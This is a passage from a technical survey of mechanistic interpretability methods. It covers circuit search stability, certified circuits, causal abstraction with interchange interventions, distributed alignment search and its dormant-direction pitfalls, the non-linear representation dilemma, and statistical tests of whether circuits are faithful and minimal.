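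Zero ablation and the mask search probably both contribute to why the circuits vary. Zeros can push the remaining components outside their normal range, and gradient descent can then find masks that rely on how they behave there. Mask searches can even produce working circuits in untrained networks, so finding a circuit this way is weak evidence that the model learned to use it. But circuits also vary without either method. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with activations from corrupted prompts instead of zeros, and changed only the order in which it tried the heads within each layer, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

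### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers can also get a different circuit by changing the example sentences. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), another paper by Méloux and co-authors, treats a circuit as the result of a statistical procedure:

$$C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat{S}(e)\}, \Lambda\big)$$

Here Ŝ(e) is the estimated importance of component e, Λ stands for settings such as the sparsity threshold, and 𝒜 is the rule that selects components from their scores. The estimates vary with the sampled inputs and how the researcher perturbs them. A circuit therefore depends on the whole procedure as well as the model, yet researchers seldom report its uncertainty. The paper found that EAP-IG circuits changed markedly when the prompts were only paraphrased.

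*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps only the components that survive changes to the set of examples. It runs an existing circuit search on many random subsets, each created by deleting each example with probability p. The method includes a component in the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and certifies its exclusion if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

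The guarantee covers up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the original dataset, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula follows from how the subsets are made. If r examples change, random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, and in those cases the change has no effect. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. With τ at 0.95 and p at 0.6, changing one example can lower a 95% share to 55% at worst. The component would keep its majority, but its share could be below the threshold, so a new run on the edited dataset might abstain on it.

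Certified circuits were often smaller than ordinary ones. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to reach its best accuracy, while the certified version reached the same accuracy with 12.9%. For the image classifier ResNet-101, certification raised accuracy on each circuit's own class from 83% to 95% and reduced the share of components from 70% to about 34%. Anani and colleagues found that the neurons removed from a circuit for digital watches included many that responded to hands and wrists.

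The guarantee applies to one search method with fixed settings, so another method could produce a different circuit that is just as stable. Redundancy could also leave the certified circuit empty. In the four-component network, where {A, B} and {C} are each sufficient, a search might find {A, B} on half of the subsets and {C} on the rest, so no component would reach 95%. This is less likely with EAP-IG, which scores edges separately and can keep both sets.

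### Different edges, one mechanism

Two circuits with different edges might carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. In each condition, they drew the words from one of four frequency bands or, as a control, from a natural mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

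In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges recurred in all three runs on the same band. Edges that ACDC found for only one band helped almost as much on the others. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions produced a gain on other bands that was 81–97% of the gain on their own band. Circuits from different bands did overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, but given this result, the difference is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

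Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit made the shared part look much less capable than it was. In the largest model, edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. When several edges are interchangeable and a search picks only one, each of them will sometimes be left out, so few edges appear in every run. The 11 edges common to the 20 IOI circuits may understate the shared structure for the same reason.

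To check that their tests could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied mainly on attention heads and the table mainly on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, while those for different rules overlapped by 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

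This is good evidence that the copying circuits do not specialise in rare or common words, but weaker evidence that they all use one mechanism, since two different ways of copying could both work on every frequency band. The shared core is more direct evidence of a single mechanism because it includes many of the heads that attend to the previous word and the induction heads that use their output, which together form a well-known copying mechanism.

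The copying circuits also overlapped much more than the two IOI circuits from the overlap penalty. Average overlap between circuits from different bands was 37–76%, depending on the model. The search used activations from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of variation: an unstable search, several minimal circuits within the same graph, and several independent mechanisms in the model. Their results support the first two but do not settle the third. Testing the third would require ablating several circuits together and comparing the damage with the damage from ablating each one alone.

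### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the model. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

The analogy only partly holds for circuits. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations predict the same result for any experiment, but the circuits researchers select, which agree on the outputs for a set of inputs, can lead to different predictions about interventions. In the four-component network, someone who knows only about {A, B} will wrongly expect ablating A to stop the output. An explanation that mentions only one route can therefore fail even a purely practical standard.

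The practical standard also depends on the purpose. Any circuit with perfect accuracy on ordinary IOI sentences is enough to predict which name GPT-2 small will prefer on them. So is the rule "choose the name that occurs once", which contains no information about the model's components. Predicting what the model will do on unusual sentences, or after an edit, requires more information about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat practical usefulness as one form of a broader virtue, success on observations not used to construct the explanation.

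Another option is to choose the sparsest circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity was not enough to single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that simplicity can mean the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank the same explanations differently.

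Even if everyone agreed on a measure of size and only one circuit was smallest, the model might not use that circuit. For IOI, sparsity favours the three-edge chain if 86.7% accuracy is enough, but that chain probably follows a rule that the intact model does not. Méloux and colleagues think a stricter use of causal abstraction could help. An explanation would have to account for all the network's states, and researchers would have to give a causal justification for leaving out any component.

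## Causal abstraction and the choice of internal variables

In a circuit search, researchers first find a circuit in the network and then work out what it computes. In causal abstraction, they start with a simple causal model of how the task might be done, then test whether the network responds to interventions as that model predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory. This approach requires a more specific hypothesis than a circuit does, because researchers must specify what each internal part represents.

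### Causal models and alignments

In causal abstraction, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, so the task is to define when one causal model is a simplification of another.

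That depends on an alignment map, which has two parts. It sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model, with an optional extra group for variables that the simple model ignores. Each group except the extra one also gets a function that converts its activations into a value of the matching variable. Let τ stand for all these functions applied together. The simple model H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if

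$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i on complete groups for which the map is defined. Solve gives the values of all the variables after a run, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model. In other words, a researcher who intervenes on the network and translates the result must get the same answer as one who translates the intervention and runs the simple model.

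### A network that adds three numbers

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, using three hidden units. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x₁ + x₂, stores x₃ separately as w, and then adds S and w. Suppose the network's actual mechanisms are

$$L_1 = x_3, \quad L_2 = x_1 - x_3, \quad L_3 = 2(x_1 + x_2), \quad \text{output} = L_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} L_3$$

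The alignment map matches L₁ with w and L₃ with S, converts L₃ to S by halving it, and ignores L₂.

To test whether L₃ matches S, the researcher performs an interchange intervention, which is activation patching on both models. Here the base, the input that receives the patch, is [1, 3, 5], and the source, the input that supplies it, is [4, 5, 6].

| Run | S | Simple model's output | L₃ | Network's output |
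|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Source | 9 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Base, with the source's value swapped in | 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 |

The network gives 14, as the simple model predicts. A second network might add the numbers in a different order, with L₃ = x₁, L₁ = x₂ + x₃ and an output of L₁ + L₃. Swapping L₃ in this network gives 4 + 8 = 12, so the swap distinguishes the two networks even though, without it, both give the right sum for every input.

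Méloux and colleagues scored their mappings by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of such swaps for which the two models' outputs match. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

The number of possible swaps grows quickly. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two results. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. There are 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of the two comparisons. Geiger and colleagues checked all of them on a network they had built by hand, but in larger tasks researchers have to test a sample of the swaps.

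### Irrelevant values and ignored components

Circuit searches exclude whole components, but an alignment map can also exclude differences within a component by assigning the same value to several activations. Geiger and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that the crimson caused the peck, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

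Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network in which two neurons compare a pair of binary inputs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

If the inputs match, both neurons are at 0. If the inputs differ, the activations are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the alignment map assigns both to "different". We can test this map by swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1), which should never change the output. The output stays the same here because later neurons depend only on the sum of the two activations.

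Ignoring a component is another matter, because a component that the simple model ignores may still affect the output. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

$$Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$$

For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. A simple model can leave out Y₃ and compute Z from x₁ + x₂ directly, using the inputs. That model is still an exact abstraction, although ablating Y₃ to zero would lower the output from 5 to 1.

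Geiger and colleagues then merge Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable that records only which number is larger, and have Z output that number. They present this as a further abstraction, and it gives the right answer for every input, but an interchange intervention shows that it merges too much. If the base is 3 and 5 and the source is 7 and 4, the intervention sets Y₁ to 3 and Y₂ to 0 in the network. The simple model then treats the first number as the larger and outputs 3, but the network outputs ½(3 + 0 + 8) = 5.5, because its output depends on the size of the difference as well as its sign.

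A successful alignment also does not guarantee that each group is minimal. In the adding network, {L₂, L₃} stands for S just as well as L₃ alone does, because the conversion can ignore L₂. To exclude L₂, the researcher has to search for the smallest group that passes, and the same search problem arises with circuits.

The predictions also cover fewer cases than the strictest tests of sufficiency. An alignment map built from interchange interventions assigns values only to activations that some input produces in that group. The hypothesis therefore makes no prediction about other activations, such as the zeros or averages that ablations often use.

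### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It checks a whole hypothesis at once by replacing the value on every connection in the network. If a connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement comes from a random input, but if it is supposed to carry a certain variable, the replacement comes from an input on which that variable has the same value. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should persist.

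In the adding network, the base input [1, 3, 5] has S = 4 and w = 5. If the researcher takes L₃ from [2, 2, 8], L₁ from [7, 1, 5] and L₂ from any input, the output should still be 9.

Causal scrubbing can detect when a hypothesis leaves out something important, but not when it includes too much. Suppose someone claims that L₂ records whether x₁ is larger than x₃, and that the output depends on this. Scrubbing would take L₂ only from inputs that agree with the base on that comparison. The output would stay at 9 because it does not depend on L₂, and the false claim would pass. An interchange intervention would show that the claim is false, because giving L₂ the opposite value should change the output but does not. In the extreme case, a hypothesis in which every component records the entire input always passes, because the only permitted replacement is the base input.

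Geiger and colleagues point out that in causal scrubbing, researchers use the simple model only to choose the replacements and never intervene on it, so the test does not establish that interventions on the two models correspond. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat scrubbing, like ordinary circuit analysis, as a test of a very simple causal model with three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the researcher has intervened.

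### Distributed alignment search

In the adding network, each variable has its own hidden unit, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 only if its inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Its two hidden neurons store the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

$$Y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad Y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

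Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the researcher wants to swap in the source's value of x₁. The network should then output 1. Swapping Y₁ alone gives hidden activations of (0.94, 0.94), which correspond to no pair of binary inputs, and the network outputs 0. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the activations are (1.28, 0.60), the same as for the input (1, 1), and the network outputs 1.

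In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it as follows.

1. Choose a simple causal model, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k to allow for the variable of interest.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
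4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
5. Make the matching swap in the simple model, and use its output as the correct answer.
6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make that answer more probable, leaving the network's weights alone.
7. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

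If the k rows of R are the directions that the method has learned, the fourth step changes the base's activations h_b to

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top} R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

where h_s is the source's activations. The training loss is the sum of −log p(y) over the examples, where y is the simple model's output after the swap and p is the probability the network gives it.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues report that DAS found the tree-like algorithm for hierarchical equality in a trained network. Earlier work had not found a match between that algorithm and groups of whole neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the same framework to argue that Llama handles cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, with base-10 addition.

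The training signal depends only on the final output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers take a low loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. But a swap could produce the right output without acting on anything the network normally uses.

### Dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this happens in practice. Their toy example has three hidden units that receive an input x:

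$$H_1 = x, \quad H_2 = 0, \quad H_3 = x, \quad \text{output} = 0 \cdot H_1 + 2 H_2 + H_3$$

The network copies its input to its output entirely through H₃. H₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, and Makelov and colleagues call this kind of direction causally disconnected. H₂ could affect the output but is always 0, a kind of direction they call dormant.

Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between H₁ and H₂. The two inputs differ along this direction because of H₁, but the swap changes both units equally. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This equals the source's output, although the swap left H₃ unchanged.

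More generally, if the direction combines a disconnected direction u with a dormant direction v, each of length 1 and at right angles, the swap gives

$$h' = h_b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u^{\top} h_s - u^{\top} h_b)(u + v)$$

The difference between the two inputs comes from u, and the effect on the output comes from v. This resembles a circuit that passes a sufficiency test through a backup route that is inactive in the intact network.

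Ablating the same direction would not reveal the problem. Zeroing it on the base input gives activations of (0.5, −0.5, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the direction appears necessary as well as sufficient. Swapping the two parts separately does reveal the problem, because neither swap changes the output. H₁ has no effect on the output, and H₂ has the same value on both inputs.

In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in IOI sentences, although Wang and colleagues' analysis had suggested that this layer contributes very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, because the layer's output weights map many directions in its activations to zero. They also found a direction in the residual stream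 that does seem to carry the position information, but relied on knowledge of the IOI circuit and further experiments to support this.

The same effect may explain an earlier finding that a small change to a layer's weights could change a fact that a model recalls, even if the fact did not seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also work through a dormant direction.

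Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They regard them as facts about the geometry of the network's representations that a good method should find. They also object to the diagnostic test, which compares a swap along the whole direction with a swap along only the part that later weights can read. In the toy network, swapping H₃ alone is clearly the right intervention and gives 5. Swapping along only the readable part of that direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8, so the correct intervention would fail the test.

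However, that calculation depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the readable part to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse. But swapping along the rescaled direction gives 5, the full effect. The readable part of the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. The example therefore cannot show whether the diagnostic test works in larger networks.

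Wu and colleagues' objection to the IOI evidence is stronger. The directions in MLP layers had an IIA between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied on changes in the logit difference, which can be large even if the model's answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues report an IIA of around 85% in their own study of the language model Alpaca, and interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. A strict IIA threshold would have excluded the MLP directions, but not the one in the toy network, where every swap succeeds.

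### Aligning any algorithm with any network

DAS considers only rotations, which are linear. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of their activations. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require it, and some networks seem to store information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues therefore asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, provided five assumptions hold:

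- The set of possible inputs is countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions make such a match possible. If a layer's activations identify the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated function can compute the value of any of the algorithm's variables from them. And if every output can be produced by some activation, the function can turn a swap into an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The function is then effectively a lookup table, and the algorithm need not describe any step of the network's computation.

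The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for randomly initialised transformers. The third can fail in theory, but current language models seem able to produce every output.

They then trained maps of increasing complexity. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two comparisons are no longer represented separately there. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, but they also reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of networks with random weights, on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

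The results for IOI were more extreme. The hypothesised variable recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The researchers aligned it with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, and IIA was close to 100% at every size even before training. The two smallest models still could not do the task after training, but the algorithm could be aligned with them too. Alignment therefore succeeded even where the theorem's last assumption failed, presumably because the map supplied computation that the network lacked.

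For one algorithm, however, IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. In this algorithm, the network for hierarchical equality copies the first object into a separate variable. Sutter and colleagues attribute the result to the limited capacity of their maps, since the information seemed to be present in the network. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the map can be found.

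Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from finding one that works. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. For the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, which makes the linear results look more trustworthy. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify this formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the linear maps may also learn part of the task.

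### Restricting the map

The theorem revives an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that to implement a computation, the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of the original argument, because it applies even when causal relations have to match.

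Their example uses two circuits that compute hierarchical equality on binary inputs. The first checks whether each pair of inputs matches, giving B₁ and B₂, and then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. The second computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, directly from the four inputs, and then copies D₂ to the output. No part of the second circuit compares only the second pair, but B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so a change of variables turns the second circuit into the first. To set B₁ in the second circuit, an experimenter would have to both fix D₁ and rewrite the function that computes D₂.

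Geiger, Harding and Icard are nevertheless inclined to accept that the second circuit implements the first algorithm. An experimenter can use the map to control the circuit in terms of the algorithm's variables, and on their view of causation, a good explanation shows how to do this. If the goal is to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what more an explanation would need. This standard doesn't help identify minimal causes, because an explanation can meet it while including a comparison that no separate component performs.

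They set a higher standard for predicting behaviour on new inputs. Someone who can compare shapes and faces by a general method should also be able to compare arrows. An alignment that uses the network's own encoding should carry over to such cases, but an artificial one probably will not. They think this may justify a preference for linear maps. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, where variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's answers on unfamiliar versions of a task. As of 2025, they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that was encoded non-linearly, though researchers had found examples in small recurrent networks.

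Sutter and colleagues found some support for this standard. When they trained a non-linear map for IOI on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. But their maps generalised to new inputs of the same kind, including in networks with random weights. Test examples must therefore differ meaningfully from the training examples, and a randomly initialised copy of the network is a useful control.

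Another approach limits which variables the map may mix. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider networks in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. They prove that every constructive abstraction built on the blocks survives if the coordinates within each block change reversibly and then move to new positions, as long as the alignment keeps track of the moves. Any other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction.

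Their example has two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, each in its own block. Define new variables

$$Y_1 = X_1 \oplus X_2, \qquad Y_2 = X_2$$

where ⊕ is XOR. No information is lost, since X₁ is Y₁ ⊕ Y₂. But setting X₁ to 0 now means copying whatever value Y₂ has into Y₁, which is no longer a matter of setting one variable to a constant. X₁ also depends on both new variables, so the two concepts no longer occupy separate blocks. The change of variables between the two equality circuits has the same fault.

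For minimality, the theorem implies that a whole block can be a meaningful unit of intervention even when its individual coordinates are not. Two networks might encode the same concept in a four-dimensional block but use different axes within it, so searching for the most important coordinate would give an arbitrary answer. But the theorem assumes that the blocks have already been identified, so it does not determine which blocks a network uses.

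### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these tests require someone to propose an algorithm first, and a network may match several. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect but incompatible mappings even in tiny networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to specify it. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply their conclusions to the large one.

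The method creates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. In each of n rounds, it checks whether one variant of the first network is at least as similar to another variant of that network as it is to a variant of the second. It then repeats the check with the networks' roles reversed. If s is the total number of times the answer is yes, the score is

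$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left| \frac{s}{n} - 1 \right|$$

If the networks use the same algorithm, each check should come out either way about equally often, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If each network always resembles its own variants more, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. Networks that ran the same program scored high. Pairs running different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs running a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity between algorithms.

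They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI, where earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high. This fits the earlier findings, but models in the same family also share their training data and much of their architecture, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The method measures similarity by how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into the other's, so it depends on an assumption much like the one behind DAS. Creating variants also requires a circuit for each network. If the circuit omits a backup route, altering that route could change how the network does the task, and the variant would no longer represent the same algorithm.

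## Tests of whether a sufficient circuit is relevant to the task

Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis about what each part of a network represents. Researchers who have only a circuit can still test whether the model relies on it. A circuit may reproduce a behaviour and yet be partly or wholly irrelevant to how the model produces it, for at least four reasons:

- Some of its parts may be idle, like D in the network whose output fires if A and B are both on or if C is on.
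- Some may be general-purpose parts that the model needs for every task.
- Some may work only when the researcher has silenced the rest of the network, as a preempted backup does.
- The search may have created the circuit, by picking one of the many combinations of components that happen to give the right answers.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six circuits from earlier work. In each test, they rejected a null hypothesis if their data would have a probability below 5% under it. The three strictest tests compare the circuit with the full model on scores such as the logit difference.

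- Equivalence: if the circuit does the same job as the model, each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: if the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the rest of the model should have no information about it. The null hypothesis is that the scores of the rest are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
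- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter. The null hypothesis is that removing the edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, at least 90% of the time.

The change from removing an edge e from a circuit C is

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x)) - s(C_{-e}(x))\,\big|$$

where s is the score and C₋ₑ is the circuit without the edge. To learn how large this is for irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added a random path from input to output to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, on the assumption that a random path contributes nothing.

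A circuit passes each test if the researchers cannot reject the null hypothesis.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled by Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a range of years | fail | fail | fail |

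The IOI and year-range circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the other two trained circuits from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the year-range circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits, which researchers had found by hand, therefore contained many unnecessary edges.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a test with too few prompts can miss a real difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit could pass by scoring far above the model on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest.

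The minimality test can also reject real causes. Suppose someone proposes {A, B, C} as the circuit in the four-component network. Removing any one of them does not stop the output, so the test would mark all three as unnecessary, like D.

### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also used an easier test of sufficiency, in which a circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. They built each random circuit by adding random paths until it reached a chosen size. The circuits for IOI and year ranges passed against random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two trained circuits passed against random circuits containing 30%.

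A circuit can beat nearly all random circuits of the same size just by including the edges the task needs, even if many of its other parts are idle. For example, if a task depends on 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, only about one random circuit in 38,000 will contain all 100.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied the same comparison to circuits found by automatic search. These circuits contained 0.4% of the model's nodes for IOI and 5.5% for year ranges, and were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits up to about 60% of the model's size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared circuits with random sets of edges in four models. At the size where each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it was 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points more faithful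 than the random set. But edges chosen separately seldom form a path from input to output, so random paths, which Shi and colleagues used, are a fairer comparison.

Random circuits are also a useful control in removal tests. Removing each of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the circuit for Python documentation no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one.

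For IOI and year ranges, however, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from a similar prompt. This did not happen when they used zeros. Replacing every activation gives the model's ordinary output on the other prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's mixes signals from two prompts, which can change the output more. The damage from removing a circuit therefore doesn't reliably measure how much of the task it performs.

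A poor result from the rest of the model also doesn't show that the circuit contains the whole mechanism. *Query Circuits* (2025) points out that a circuit and its complement (all the edges outside it) can both be unfaithful if neither has everything it needs. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the complements scored about 0.1 to 0.2, similar to random circuits.

### Parts that every task needs

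A circuit can pass all these comparisons because it contains parts the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores, using either EAP-IG or RelP. The task's circuit S consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then measured how much of each example's circuit Cᵢ belonged to the task's circuit:

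$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy. If Δ(A, B) is the loss on task A after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap for A is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta(A, A) - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta(A, B)$$

A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much harm, on average, as removing the task's own.

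| Units | Search method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples but hardly distinguish one task from another. Neuron circuits do distinguish tasks, except on IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, most of the neurons that matter for one example are missing from the task's circuit.

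For heads and blocks, the circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

Removing many components from a model will do some harm whatever they are. Li and Subramani therefore also removed a random set from outside the circuit, which was supposed to contain the same number of units of each type. They defined necessity as

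$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

EAP-IG circuits averaged 0.56 for heads and blocks and 0.49 for neurons. But no control can exactly match the circuits of heads and blocks. The addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, which leaves none for the control, and 24 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The 0.56 may therefore partly reflect the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing attention heads. A small specificity gap would also be unsurprising if every task's circuit includes most of the MLP blocks. Neuron circuits don't have this problem, because most neurons lie outside them.

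Excluding the parts that circuits share did not usually reveal a task's own mechanism. When Li and Subramani removed only the parts of one task's circuit that another's lacked, accuracy on other tasks generally fell about as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception. When they removed the parts exclusive to its circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

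### Irrelevant parts and background conditions

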